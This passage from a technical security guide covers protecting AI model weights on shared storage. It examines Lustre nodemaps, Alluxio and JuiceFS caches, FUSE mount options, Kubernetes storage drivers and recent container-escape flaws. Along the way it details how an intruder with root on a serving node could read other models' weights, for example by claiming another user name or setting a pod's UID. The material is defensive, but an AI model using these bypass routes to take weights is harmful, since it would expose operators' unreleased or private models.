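To save processor time, GSSIAM checks the token only when the session opens. The client doesn't sign or encrypt later requests, although one server periodically checks with the identity system that the session is still valid. Someone who could insert traffic into the connection might therefore be able to act as the client, so the network still needs protection. A token stolen from a node could also work elsewhere until it expired, unless the identity system tied it to that machine.

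#### Release status

As of the most recent accounts by Lustre's developers, neither feature had been released. In September 2025, Buisson said that key-only identification was still in progress and needed to support Kerberos before it could go into the main code. In 2026, the Lustre Collective listed key-only identification among improvements for version 2.18 and later. Wang projected GSSIAM for "a future 2.18 version". Operators can follow progress in tickets LU-19079 and LU-19921, but shouldn't plan on using either feature until it appears in the release notes for the version they run.

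### Nodes that serve more than one model

A client belongs to only one nodemap, which makes scheduling harder. If a node serves both `chat-large` and `embed-small`, its nodemap must allow both directories, so root on the node can read both.

Before version 2.17, a nodemap could have only one fileset, so a node that needed two models had to mount a directory that contained both. Kumar (2021), in *Restricting sub directory mounts/access*, ran into this limit when he wanted some machines to see everything except one sensitive dataset, because a fileset can only include a directory, not exclude one. Another user suggested putting the sensitive data and the rest under separate parent directories. On a filesystem that holds model weights, the operator would have to group directories by which nodes need them.

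The Sanger Institute uses hard links, which are additional names for the same file, so an administrator can put a reference file in a project's directory without copying it. The same method could give a group of nodes one directory with exactly the shards of the models it serves. Anyone building an inventory would then have to look for extra links, because a list of directory paths would miss them.

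Version 2.17 allows one primary fileset and up to 255 alternates, each of which can be read-only. To admit the `chat` nodes to `embed-small` as well, the operator would add one line:

```
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name chat --fileset /models/embed-small --alt
```

The node's fixed identity must also be able to read both models. This works here because `embed-small` is open to everyone, but two private models would need a single identity with access to both.

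Serving two models per node increases the exposure. If each of the 180 smaller nodes in the hypothetical fleet served two of the 18 small models, each model would run on 20 nodes instead of 10. At a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise per node, the risk to each small model would rise from 1.0% to 2.0%, still far below the 33% on an open share.

The number of nodemaps could also become a problem. The operator would need 21, one for each of the fleet's 19 models in service plus `storage` and `default`. If any two models could share a node, there would be 171 possible pairs. The Sanger Institute, writing about an older Lustre release, says its supplier supported only 32 nodemaps per filesystem, while the institute had almost 200 projects. An operator can keep the number down by deciding in advance which models may share nodes.

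#### Moving nodes between models

To reassign a node, the operator moves its address from one nodemap to another and remounts the filesystem. According to the manual, a change normally reaches the servers in about ten seconds.

NVIDIA found that if its software added a node to a nodemap, removed it and added it again in quick succession, the management server didn't always apply the changes in order. A node could therefore keep access that the operator thought they had revoked. NVIDIA solved this by queuing the changes for each node and waiting for each one to take effect. In Traill's example, adding a node through this system took about 2.6 seconds.

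Version 2.17 also has dynamic nodemaps for assignments that change often, such as one per computing job. The operator creates each one directly on the servers as the child of a permanent nodemap. A child can't reach directories outside its parent's filesets, and can't have more powers than its parent unless the parent allows it.

Dynamic nodemaps exist only in memory and disappear when a server restarts. If the parent nodemap allows 18 models and the child allows one, a node that reconnects before the operator restores the child might get access to all 18. *Dynamic Nodemap* (Buisson, 2024) describes a safeguard in which the client keeps retrying until the child nodemap should be back. Operators who use dynamic nodemaps should test what a node can mount just after a restart.

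### Requests that skip the directories

An NFS client may be able to reach files outside the exported directory by naming them directly. Lustre clients can also refer to a file by a number, called a file identifier (FID), instead of a path. A fileset limits which directory a client can mount, but the client might still use FIDs to read files outside that directory unless the servers refuse those requests.

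According to the manual, isolated tenants can't read or see each other's files, even if they have root on their clients. The configuration above omits the `byfid_ops` role, which controls some operations by FID, such as deleting a file. If the metadata server did process a client's request for a file outside its fileset, it would still check permissions under the mapped identity. In the example, the `chat` nodes would act as UID 2002, which can't read `next-large`.

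The storage servers are a bigger concern, because they send the data but the metadata server makes the permission checks. A hostile client might skip the metadata server and ask a storage server for the pieces of a file. Vef and Buisson describe a change for version 2.17 and later that labels each stored piece with its file's FID, owner, group and project. They say the labels make it possible to check a piece against a nodemap's identity mapping. This suggests that older storage servers couldn't reliably make that check, but they don't say in the talk whether newer servers refuse such a request by default.

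It's safer not to rely on a fileset alone to protect a valuable model until the operator has confirmed how their version behaves. Each model should have a different owner so that an ownership check can distinguish them. An unreleased model is safer on a separate filesystem with its own storage servers.

#### Encrypting the files

Client-side encryption gives some protection even if a storage server answers every request. Since version 2.14, a Lustre client can encrypt a file before sending it to the servers, which never receive the key. If each model has its own key, an intruder on node B who obtained pieces of `chat-large` would have only encrypted data.

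Ihara's configuration does this for each tenant. After the administrator locks a tenant's directory, even root on the management machine can't read its files. The backup machine in the example couldn't read them either, because Lustre can't yet back up or restore encrypted files without their key. The operator would have to give the backup machine every key or back up the models some other way.

Serving nodes need their encryption keys to start unattended, so root on node A could still read `chat-large`. Encryption also leaves file sizes, permissions and dates visible, and in some configurations file names too. An operator should measure its effect on loading time before encrypting a whole fleet's models.

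#### Software flaws

Server bugs can let attackers bypass correctly configured restrictions. Lustre versions before 2.12.3 had a flaw (CVE-2019-20427) that let a client crash a server with a malformed request, and possibly run code on it. Versions 2.13 to 2.15.3 had faulty access control (CVE-2023-51786) that could give attackers extra privileges and sensitive information. An intruder who controls the servers can read every unencrypted model stored on them, so operators should install server security updates promptly.

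### CephFS, IBM Storage Scale and WEKA

Other parallel filesystems divide access differently, but root on a client can still use whatever access that client has.

CephFS, the filesystem of the open-source storage system Ceph, gives each client a key that can be limited to read-only access to one path. As in Lustre, the metadata servers enforce the path limit, while separate storage servers send the data. On the storage servers, the key's permissions apply to pools or namespaces, divisions of the stored data that don't automatically follow directories. If two models share a namespace, a client whose key covers only one model's path may still be able to read the other's data directly. Each model therefore needs its own pool or namespace, and a key limited to that pool or namespace.

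IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, trusts the machines in a cluster heavily, because each one runs part of the filesystem. The main boundary is between clusters, so an operator can put the serving nodes in a separate cluster and let it mount only certain filesystems, read-only and with root squashed. Root on a serving node could still switch to another user, so models meant for different readers should be on different filesystems.

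WEKA, a commercial filesystem popular for GPU clusters, can require clients to present a login token to mount a filesystem. It can also divide filesystems between organisations, each with its own users. The token controls access to a whole filesystem, so here too, separating models requires putting them on separate filesystems. Anyone with root on a node can use any token stored there.

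## Caching layers between object storage and the serving nodes

An object store can give every serving node its own credential and let each credential read only one model. A cache in front of the store can undo that separation, because it fetches files with a credential of its own. Unless the cache checks each node's permissions, any node that can reach it can read every model the cache can fetch.

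### Whose identity counts at each hop

Suppose the three example models are in an Amazon S3 bucket called `models`, and node B holds a key that grants read access only to `embed-small`. If node B requests `next-large`, S3 rejects the request. Root on node B can't get around this by switching to another user, since S3 ignores UIDs and checks a signature made with the node's secret key.

The operator then adds Alluxio to speed up loading. They connect `s3://models/` to `/models` in Alluxio's namespace, the single directory tree that Alluxio's *Underlying Storage* describes, and give Alluxio a key for the whole bucket. When a program on node B now opens a shard of `next-large`, the request can make four hops:

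| Hop | Identity the receiver sees | What decides the request |
|---|---|---|
| Program to the node's kernel | The program's UID and groups | Whether that user may use the mount, and sometimes the permission bits |
| Kernel to the FUSE process | The same UID and main group | Any checks built into the FUSE process |
| FUSE process to a cache worker | An Alluxio client | Alluxio's edition and settings |
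| Worker to the bucket | Alluxio's storage key | The bucket's policy for that key |

S3 checks only Alluxio's key against the bucket's policy, and that key gives access to every model. Node B can therefore receive a file that its own key would not let it read directly from S3.

The third hop most needs a check, but the worker may not know which user made the request. An older manual, Alluxio's *FUSE-based POSIX API*, describes each FUSE process as essentially a long-running Alluxio client. If that client has one identity, the worker can't distinguish the users behind it. The FUSE example in Alluxio's *Audit Log*, which is from the commercial edition, also suggests this, since it shows an anonymous user reading a file.

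If a worker already holds the data, the fourth hop doesn't happen. Tightening the bucket's policy therefore may not stop nodes from reading a cached model, and deleting the model from the bucket may not stop them immediately. In its notes for a 3.8 release, Alluxio reports improved cleanup after objects are deleted or overwritten, which reduces stale data. An operator who withdraws a model should remove it from both the cache and the bucket.

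### Where the storage key is

A cache's configuration may expose the storage key. An Alluxio example for Kubernetes puts the S3 key in the mount options, inside an object that describes the underlying storage, so anyone allowed to read that object can read the key. Fluid, which manages caches such as Alluxio on Kubernetes, can instead take the key from a Kubernetes secret, as shown in its documentation page *accelerate different storage*. The operator can then restrict who may read the key without hiding the rest of the cache's configuration.

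But the workers still need the key to fetch missing files. Workers commonly run on serving nodes, and an intruder with root on such a node can probably extract the key from the worker's configuration or memory. The intruder can then read the bucket directly from any machine the bucket's policy allows. Alluxio's 3.8 notes also describe an option that requires clients to hold credentials for the underlying storage, which would put the key on serving nodes even if the workers ran elsewhere.

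A cache also speeds up reads of the weights. In a single-node test described in Alluxio's *AI 3.9-16.0.0 Release Notes*, reads reached 49.5 GB/s over a 400 Gbps network with RDMA. At that speed, a node could read a 554 GiB model in about 12 seconds.

### What the kernel checks on a FUSE mount

By default, the kernel lets only the user who mounted a FUSE filesystem use it. Even root can't open files on another user's mount. For the mounting user, the kernel doesn't check the files' permission bits.

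This default often interferes with serving. In Alluxio's container image, the account that runs FUSE has UID 1000, so an inference engine running as UID 2001 could get a "permission denied" error. Alluxio recommends fixing this with the mount option `allow_other`, which admits every user on the machine, including root. The kernel checks permission bits only if the operator also sets `default_permissions`.

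| Mount options | Who may use the mount | Does the kernel check permission bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The mounting user | No |
| `allow_root` | The mounting user and root | No |
| `default_permissions` | The mounting user | Yes |
| `allow_other` | Everyone on the machine | No |
| `allow_other` and `default_permissions` | Everyone on the machine | Yes |

According to *mount.fuse3(8)*, the Linux manual page for these options, a request must pass the kernel's check as well as any check by the filesystem. The page advises developers whose filesystems don't check permissions to turn on `default_permissions`.

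The kernel's permission check depends on the owners and permission bits it receives. An object store doesn't record Unix owners, so these values may come from the cache's settings and not reflect the bucket's policy. Some FUSE filesystems also accept options that replace the owner, group or permission bits of every file. If all the models then appear to belong to UID 1000 and allow everyone to read, `default_permissions` can't limit which users read which models. Alluxio also has the kernel cache file attributes for 60 seconds by default, so changes to them can take time to reach the node.

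With accurate permissions, `default_permissions` can still stop, for example, an inference engine running as `svc-embed` from opening `next-large`. It doesn't stop root, who can switch to the owner's UID or mount the filesystem again without the option. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* page also describes a module setting that lets root access every FUSE mount, whatever its options. All of these checks run on the serving node, so they can't protect other models once an intruder controls the node.

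### User names supplied by the client

A cache can do better by checking permissions on its own servers, but it then needs a trustworthy identity to check them against. The open-source edition of Alluxio doesn't have one by default.

*Security*, in Alluxio's open-source manual, describes a default mode called SIMPLE, in which the client gives the server a user name. The client uses the operating system's user name unless another is set in its configuration with `alluxio.security.login.username`. Alibaba Cloud, which offers Alluxio to its customers, explains that the client includes the name in each request and the server uses it to identify the user. AUTH_SYS on NFS works the same way, but with numeric IDs instead of names.

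Alluxio then applies Unix-like permissions. Like Lustre, it looks up the user's groups itself, but it does so for whichever user the client named. An intruder with root on node B could therefore claim to be `svc-next` and read `next-large`.

Two other defaults also weaken the permissions. New files are readable by everyone, so an intruder often wouldn't need to claim another name. The user who runs Alluxio's master process is also a superuser. NFS servers have root squash to stop a client from acting as UID 0, but the manual's account of SIMPLE includes no similar protection against a client giving the superuser's name.

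The other authentication modes in the open-source edition are no better for a production fleet. NOSASL ignores the user, which makes permission checks impossible. A third mode lets operators supply their own login code, but Alluxio calls it experimental and says to use it only in tests. The open-source edition also doesn't encrypt traffic between its services.

An S3 interface controls access only if the server verifies requests. According to *CVE-2026-79787* (2026), a record in the public software-flaw database OSV, the S3 proxy in open-source Alluxio, up to version 2.9.5, doesn't verify request signatures by default. It takes the user name from a request without confirming that the sender holds that user's key. An attacker without a login can therefore act as any user and read, change or delete data. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, and the record doesn't list the commercial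 edition as affected.

### What the commercial edition's controls cover

Alluxio Enterprise AI, the commercial edition, has stronger controls, but they don't all apply to the FUSE mount that inference engines usually read. The main ones are:

- OpenID Connect (OIDC), a login standard under which an identity provider issues signed tokens. Alluxio checks a token's signature and expiry date and takes the user's name, groups and roles from it.
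- Apache Ranger, a policy server on which an administrator sets who may read or write each path.
- Open Policy Agent (OPA), which decides who may carry out management tasks.

The table combines the coverage given in Alluxio's *Authentication*, Alluxio's *Authorization* and the audit log documentation:

| Interface | Token login | Access policies | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Yes | Ranger | Yes |
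| Hadoop filesystem | Yes | Ranger | Yes |
| FUSE | Not listed | Not listed under Ranger | Yes |
| HTTP server for the Python SDK | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Management | Yes | OPA | Yes |

The FUSE row doesn't prove that the mount has no access control. Alluxio's FUSE guide refers readers who want fine-grained control to instructions called "Enabling Authorization for FUSE". An operator should ask Alluxio where that feature checks permissions and how it identifies the user. If the FUSE process on the node does the checking, root can replace that process. If the workers do it but accept a user name from the node, root can supply another name. The feature would protect against root only if the workers verified an identity that the node couldn't forge. Until the operator has tested Alluxio's answers, they should assume in the inventory that root on any node with the mount can read the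 whole namespace.

The S3 and Hadoop interfaces may offer different protection, even though their rows in the table look alike. For S3, the operator turns on login and Ranger in the workers' configuration, so the workers can reject a request. For Hadoop, Alluxio's instructions put both sets of options in the client's configuration. This suggests that the client's own software checks the token and the policy, and that someone with root on the client could remove the checks. S3 is the better choice for a node that an intruder might take over.

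Ranger policies apply to paths in Alluxio, not in the bucket, so an operator can't reuse the bucket's policy as is. Reading a file requires read permission on that file, and a rule that denies access overrides one that allows it. In Alluxio's example configuration, the workers check for policy changes every 30 seconds. Alluxio tells operators to turn off a fallback that checks ordinary permission bits when Ranger doesn't grant access. With the fallback on, a file whose permission bits let everyone read it would be readable even without a Ranger rule.

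Companies whose underlying storage is a Hadoop filesystem may already have suitable access policies. Tencent Cloud's *Support for Authentication* shows how to link Alluxio to the Ranger files that Hadoop uses, so both can follow the same rules. This integration is off by default.

OPA separates teams in Alluxio's management console and management interface, where it can prevent one team from loading another's data into the cache. It doesn't decide who may read a file through FUSE, which is easy to miss because Alluxio's *Release Notes* present OPA as support for "multi-tenancy". It's still worth setting up, because someone who can add mounts can make another bucket readable to every node. Alluxio's sample policy lets only the highest-level administrators add mounts.

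### Containers that share one mount

On Kubernetes, Alluxio creates a PVC for its FUSE mount when the operator installs the cache. Pods on the same node that use the claim share one FUSE process. Each pod mounts the whole namespace by default, so pods that serve different models can open the same files unless something else restricts them.

Separate Kubernetes namespaces, which keep teams' objects apart, don't necessarily keep teams out of the Alluxio cache. A team in another namespace could give itself access if it is allowed to create claims there that name Alluxio's storage class, the template from which Kubernetes provides the mount. The operator can prevent this by setting a quota of zero for the class in namespaces that don't need it.

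To isolate teams from each other, Alluxio recommends a type of temporary volume that shows a pod only one subdirectory. Version 3.9 made this the replacement for `subPath`, an older Kubernetes setting that did much the same but often left pods with a broken mount after the FUSE process restarted.

The pod's definition names the subdirectory, so the restriction depends on who can edit that definition. A team with edit access could request `/models/next-large` instead of `/models/embed-small`. Several subdirectories can also share one FUSE process, which can still reach everything behind them. A program confined to its container sees only `embed-small`, but root on the node isn't confined. Root could also start another FUSE process. According to Alluxio's *FUSE-based POSIX API*, one node can run several, and each exposes the whole namespace by default.

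### Shared base models at NetEase Games

The experience of NetEase Games, a Chinese company, illustrates why operators accept this kind of sharing. Its account appeared in 2026 on the website of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Fluid. NetEase runs language models for game characters, content generation and internal services. Demand varies with player activity, so the company wanted to start GPU nodes only when it needed them. But for models with around 70 billion parameters, fetching the weights from remote storage could take tens of minutes.

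NetEase reports three loading times for one representative workload:

| Arrangement | Loading time |
|---|---|
| Direct reads from storage in another region | 42 minutes |
| Alluxio cache | 14 minutes |
| Alluxio cache filled in advance by Fluid | 3 minutes |

Further tuning cut the startup time of two services to about one minute, and in some cases to below 30 seconds. The company reported these figures itself without describing the model or network, and CNCF has an interest in promoting Fluid. Still, the figures show why it would be hard to remove the cache from a fleet that frequently starts and stops nodes.

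NetEase's teams work in separate Kubernetes namespaces but often use the same base models. Caching a model separately for each team wasted memory and made versions harder to manage. The company now keeps the shared models in one namespace and uses Fluid to give the other teams references to them, so each model needs only one cached copy.

A shared cache works well for a base model that every team is allowed to read. Separate copies would protect nothing, since every team would have the same file. But if a model is tuned on one team's private data, only that team needs it, so putting it in the shared cache saves little memory and may let other teams' nodes read it.

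NetEase says Fluid can isolate datasets from each other, with access control based on Kubernetes's own mechanisms. Those mechanisms can determine which pods receive a mount, but they don't limit what root can do with a mount already on the node or with a direct connection to the cache workers. Fluid can also switch from Alluxio to another cache, such as JuiceFS, without changing how teams refer to their data. The new cache may check identities differently, so the operator should redo the inventory after a switch.

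Filling the cache in advance also puts weights on the workers' disks before any serving node requests them, and copies left on those disks are a separate risk. NetEase sometimes shrinks the cache after the nodes have loaded their models. This removes some copies, but a node that still has the mount could make the cache fetch the model again.

### JuiceFS puts more trust in the client

JuiceFS also presents object storage as a FUSE mount, but it doesn't need cache workers between the node and the bucket. It keeps file contents in the bucket and everything else, including names, owners and permissions, in a separate database. The sample mount command in BestHub's *In‑Depth Analysis of JuiceFS Permission Management* takes the database's address and a local directory. The client on the node then connects directly to the database.

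In the open-source edition, the operator normally saves the bucket's key in that database when creating the filesystem. Clients look up the key and use it to read the bucket directly, so any node that can mount the filesystem can obtain the key. Alluxio can at least keep its key on worker machines that serve no models, provided the operator doesn't use features that require the key on the clients.

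JuiceFS supports permission bits and access lists, which name further users and groups who may read a file. BestHub explains that either the kernel or JuiceFS evaluates them. Both run on the client, so these checks restrict ordinary users of a node but not root. The mount options that squash root or all users have the same limit because the JuiceFS client process changes the UID. Root can restart that process without the option, or use the database login and bucket key directly. NFS and Lustre squash users on the server, which an intruder on the node doesn't control.

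A bucket policy can't separate models within one JuiceFS filesystem either, because JuiceFS splits files into numbered blocks whose names don't indicate which model they belong to. To keep two models apart, an operator should give each its own JuiceFS filesystem, with a different database login and a bucket key that can't read the other's blocks.

### Limiting what each node can read

#### Keep the unreleased model out of the cache

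The simplest change is to give the cache a key that can't read `next-large`. No serving node needs that model, so this doesn't slow serving. If a copy is already in the cache, the operator must also remove it. Unless the cache has to write to the bucket, the key should be read-only so that an intruder can't use it to replace the master copies.

#### One cache for each sensitivity group

Models with different readers can go in different caches. Here is part of a configuration for a cache that holds only public models, adapted from Alluxio's S3 example:

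```yaml
apiVersion: k8s-operator.alluxio.com/v1
kind: UnderFileSystem
metadata:
  name: public-models
  namespace: cache-public
spec:
  alluxioCluster: public
  path: s3://models/public
  mountPath: /models
  mountOptions:
    s3a.accessKeyId: <key that reads only s3://models/public>
    # plus the matching secret key
```

A second cache for private models would have its own cluster, bucket folder and key. The operator would also need firewall rules that let each group of nodes reach only its own cache. Without them, a user with root access on a node in the public group could connect to the private cache's workers.

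In the hypothetical fleet of 400 nodes, the operator could build one cache for the nodes that serve the large model and another for those that serve the small ones, and leave the unreleased model out of both. This gives 3,460 client-model pairs, the same as the pooled arrangement, compared with 8,000 for a single cache for everything.

Spare disk space is harder to share between two caches than within one, and a base model that both groups use takes up twice the space. A node that belongs to both groups needs two FUSE processes. Alluxio's standard production profile limits each process to 36 GiB of memory, so the two could use up to 72 GiB.

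#### A separate key for each mount

Alluxio lets an operator set options for each mount, so one cache can use different keys for different bucket folders. This limits the damage if somebody steals one key. But a node that can read two mounts still gets the models in both, because Alluxio uses the right key for each. Separate keys therefore work best with separate caches.

#### A subdirectory for each pod

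Showing each pod only its own model's directory takes little effort, and it helps if an intruder takes over the inference engine but can't escape the container. It doesn't reduce the number of pairs in the inventory, which is based on an intruder who has root on the node.

#### The S3 interface instead of FUSE

An operator who wants one cache with separate permissions can have the inference engines read through Alluxio's S3 interface. The operator gives node B a token for `svc-embed` and writes a Ranger policy that lets that user read only `embed-small`. The Alluxio workers check the token and the policy. Root on node B can use or copy the token, as it could a Kerberos key on NFS, but the token doesn't give access to `next-large`. The engine needs a loader that can read from S3, and something has to renew the token before it expires.

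This protects the other models only if node B can't reach the cache any other way. Removing the FUSE mount isn't enough, because root could start a new FUSE process and connect to the same workers. The HTTP server for Alluxio's Python SDK can also send files, and Alluxio doesn't list it among the interfaces with token login. The operator should block both routes with a firewall. Workers in version 3.9 can offer their services on separate network connections, so an operator could give serving nodes a network that carries only S3 traffic.

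The workers must also run on other machines. If node B hosts a worker, root on node B can read the worker's cached files from disk, and probably take the storage key, without sending a request that Ranger could reject. Moving the workers gives up the speed of reading from a local disk. Once they are elsewhere, operators should encrypt S3 traffic with TLS, which Alluxio's *Security* overview says they can do. Otherwise, anyone who copied a token from the network could use it until it expired.

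## Containers, node mounts and serving without a mount

On Kubernetes, an intruder who takes over an inference engine starts inside a container, usually with a limited view of the node. If only one model is visible in the container, the intruder has to get past the container's limits to reach the others. The node itself enforces those limits, so they stop working once somebody gains root there. An operator can strengthen them, enforce access outside the node, or drop the shared mount and have each engine fetch only its own model.

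### How a container gets its files

Kubernetes usually leaves mounting to a storage driver, a program that follows the Container Storage Interface (CSI) and runs on every node that needs the storage. A container gets its files like this:

1. The pod names a claim. Kubernetes matches it to a persistent volume, a record that says which driver, server and directory to use.
2. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node, calls the driver through a local socket, as NetApp describes.
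3. The driver mounts the filesystem on the node. It then makes the requested directory appear in a folder that the kubelet keeps for the pod. This is a bind mount, which gives an existing directory a second location without copying anything.
4. The container runtime, the program that starts containers, binds that folder to a path inside the container, such as `/models`.
5. vLLM opens a shard. The node's kernel sends the request to the file server from the node's own address, with vLLM's UID.

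The server therefore can't identify which container a request came from. If the driver has mounted the whole share and bound a different directory into each container, only one model is visible inside the container for `embed-small`, while root on the node can see all three. Some drivers mount only the requested directory. Root then sees less at first, but can mount the rest if the server allows the node to do so.

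The Lustre Collective calls this arrangement container-based tenancy and describes it as common in recent shared AI clusters. In its slides for the 2026 Lustre User Group, it praises the flexibility but warns that isolation is "fully dependent on K8s/Container security". In the node-based alternative, each tenant has its own machines, and the Lustre servers use nodemaps to enforce the boundary between tenants.

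The key-based nodemap identification planned for a later Lustre release could narrow this gap. According to the slides, it would let one client hold several tenants' mounts, each opened with its own key. Root on a node could still use every key there, but not the keys of tenants whose pods run elsewhere.

### Ways past the container's limits

#### Choosing a user number

A pod's definition can set the UID and group IDs its containers run under. On an NFS share with AUTH_SYS, the node passes those numbers to the server. Anyone who is allowed to create pods and mount the whole share can therefore set the UID to 2003 and read `next-large`, without escaping the container or becoming root. The researchers who studied SAP AI Core also used the ability to choose a UID to get past a network filter.

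The typical tutorial doesn't specify which user the model server runs as. In DigitalOcean's guide, for example, the download job runs as UID 1000, but the vLLM deployment doesn't set a user, so it runs as the container image's default user. The deployment also mounts the whole model library without marking it read-only.

#### Host directories

A `hostPath` volume mounts a directory from the node's disk into a container. Monitoring agents often need one. If that directory is where the kubelet keeps pods' volumes, the models of every pod on the node may be visible from the container.

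Kubernetes has rules against this, the Pod Security Standards, with three levels named Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. A pod with a `hostPath` volume doesn't start under Baseline or Restricted. But a storage driver can supply similar access by another route. Datadog's *CSI Driver* page presents this as a benefit, because the company's driver can share its agent's sockets with pods whatever standard their namespace follows. That use is reasonable, but it shows why an operator has to review what each installed driver will mount.

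#### Privileged storage drivers

The driver needs broad privileges on the node. According to the post that introduced the interface (Kubernetes, 2018), most drivers need bidirectional mount propagation, which makes mounts created inside the driver's container visible on the node. Only privileged pods may use it. Kubernetes CSI's *Deploying CSI Driver on Kubernetes* adds that mount propagation can share volumes with other pods on the same node. The installation instructions for Klustre CSI, a small Lustre driver, set its whole namespace to the Privileged level and give the driver access to the kubelet's plugin and pod directories.

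The inventory should list anyone who controls the driver's container as having root on the node. Since the driver normally runs on every node that mounts the share, a tampered driver image could give an intruder control of the whole fleet.

A bug can also make a driver misuse its privileges. Rita Zhang (2026), writing for the Kubernetes Security Response Committee, announced a flaw in the Kubernetes driver for NFS, which version 4.13.1 fixes. A volume record containing a path with `../` could make the driver delete or change directories outside the intended one. Zhang advised that untrusted users shouldn't be able to create persistent volumes. Although the flaw threatened files with damage rather than theft, this advice also applies to reading, because a user who can write the volume record can name any directory on the server.

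#### Code and tokens inside the mount

Some models come with their own Python code. Intel notes that loading one runs that code from the model's Hugging Face repository as the container's main process. Its containers allow this only for models that need it, and an operator can forbid it altogether by setting `INFERENCE_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE=false`.

A writable share can let an intruder move from one container to another without attacking the second container's software. If the intruder can change the Python files of a model that another team serves, that team's engine may run the intruder's code when it next loads the model. Intel recommends mounting a filled cache read-only and giving write access only to the container that downloads models.

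A mounted cache can also contain its owner's Hugging Face login token, and Intel warns that the container then logs in as that person. On shared systems, Intel advises using a dedicated cache directory and passing the token separately as a Kubernetes secret. An init container, which finishes before the engine starts, can use the token to download the model, so the serving container never receives the token.

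DigitalOcean's example passes the token to the vLLM container as well, although the weights are already on the share. An operator who copies the example can probably delete those lines.

### Three recent escapes

Even a well-configured container relies on software that sometimes has flaws. Three such flaws, from 2025 and 2026, affected different layers of an ordinary GPU node.

| Layer | Flaw | Affected | Fixed in |
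|---|---|---|---|
| Container runtime (runc) | CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 | All earlier versions, for the first flaw | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |
| Linux kernel (Copy Fail) | CVE-2026-31431 | Kernels since 2017 | 7.0, 6.19.12, 6.18.22, 6.12.85, 6.6.137, 6.1.170, 5.15.204 and 5.10.254 |

#### runc

Docker and Kubernetes commonly use runc to start containers. The Open Container Initiative's *runc v1.3.3* announced three flaws in runc that each allowed a full breakout from the container. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) explains that an attacker needed to start a container with a specially prepared image or mount configuration. A company that runs only images it has checked therefore faced much less risk than a platform that accepts customers' images.

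CNCF also says that an intruder who escapes a container may gain control of the kubelet, and with it every other pod on the node, and might then take over the cluster. Controlling the node is already enough to read any weights the file server lets that node access.

#### NVIDIA's toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a node's GPUs available inside containers, so many serving fleets depend on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* page describes a timing flaw in the toolkit that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Its severity score of 8.5 out of 10 assumes that the damage can spread beyond the toolkit. Red Hat lists no practical workaround, so updating is the only remedy. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the record to 1 July and also lists versions up to 26.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on Kubernetes, as affected.

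A year earlier, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, a similar flaw in versions before 1.17.8 let an attacker run code with raised privileges while a container was starting. An operator who updates the kernel and runc but forgets the GPU software leaves the machines that hold the weights vulnerable to these flaws.

#### Copy Fail

Copy Fail lets an ordinary user become root by changing Linux's in-memory copy of a file, even one the user may only read. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori, with help from an AI code scanner. It lists 4.17 as the first affected kernel, while UCLA's *CVE-2026-31431* notice lists 4.14. Both date the flaw to 2017, when 4.14 came out, so 4.14 is the safer assumption.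 The fixed versions in the table come from VPNCentral's *CISA warns Linux Copy Fail flaw is being exploited*. Distributions often add the fix to older kernels, so an operator should also check the distribution's notice.

Operators had little time to respond. The kernel's developers committed a fix on 1 April 2026, and Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April with a working exploit. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) warned on 30 April that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel, and told administrators to protect Kubernetes nodes first. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) reported that attackers were using the flaw by 4 May and that it could also break container isolation. Until they had a fixed kernel, administrators could disable the affected module, though this could break programs that used it.

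According to a summary in Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, strict pod settings didn't stop the exploit, because neither the Restricted standard nor the default system call filter blocked the call it needed. It also worked unchanged on most major distributions, so an operator who ran two distributions to keep one flaw from opening every node would have gained nothing against this exploit.

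Copy Fail is the kind of shared flaw behind the 5% assumption in the fleet calculation, although an intruder still needs a foothold on each node before using it. More such flaws seem likely. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. The count doesn't show how many of them would let an intruder out of a container, and Depthfirst sells security tools. Still, all the containers on a node share one kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat the limits on all of them at once.

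### Limiting each container to one model

#### One claim per model

The simplest improvement is to replace the claim for the whole library with one read-only claim per model. Here are the relevant parts of a configuration for `embed-small` on an NFS share:

```yaml
# The volume holds one model and is reserved for one claim
apiVersion: v1
kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: embed-small
spec:
  capacity:
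    storage: 20Gi
  accessModes: [ReadOnlyMany]
  storageClassName: ""
  claimRef:
    namespace: embed
    name: embed-small
  mountOptions: [ro]
  nfs:
    server: 10.0.0.5
    path: /srv/models/embed-small
---
# Settings in the serving pod
spec:
  securityContext:
    runAsUser: 2001
    runAsGroup: 4000
  containers:
    - name: vllm
      volumeMounts:
        - name: weights
          mountPath: /models/embed-small
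          readOnly: true
  volumes:
    - name: weights
      persistentVolumeClaim:
        claimName: embed-small
```

The operator also creates the claim in the `embed` namespace. The `claimRef` lines stop a claim in another namespace from taking the volume. The download job needs its own writable volume, preferably in a namespace that the serving teams can't use.

An intruder who takes over vLLM can now read only one model and can't change it. Root on the node is still unrestricted. If the server exports the whole share to the node, root can still read all three models, and the inventory still has 15 pairs.

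#### Rules on user numbers

The pod above specifies UID 2001, but its author could specify another. An admission rule, which Kubernetes applies before it accepts a pod, can require the right UID. The Restricted standard isn't enough, because it forbids root but allows any other UID. The operator needs an additional rule for each namespace, such as "pods in `embed` run as UID 2001 and group 4000, with no other groups". The rule must cover every container in the pod, including init containers and the temporary ones that administrators add for debugging.

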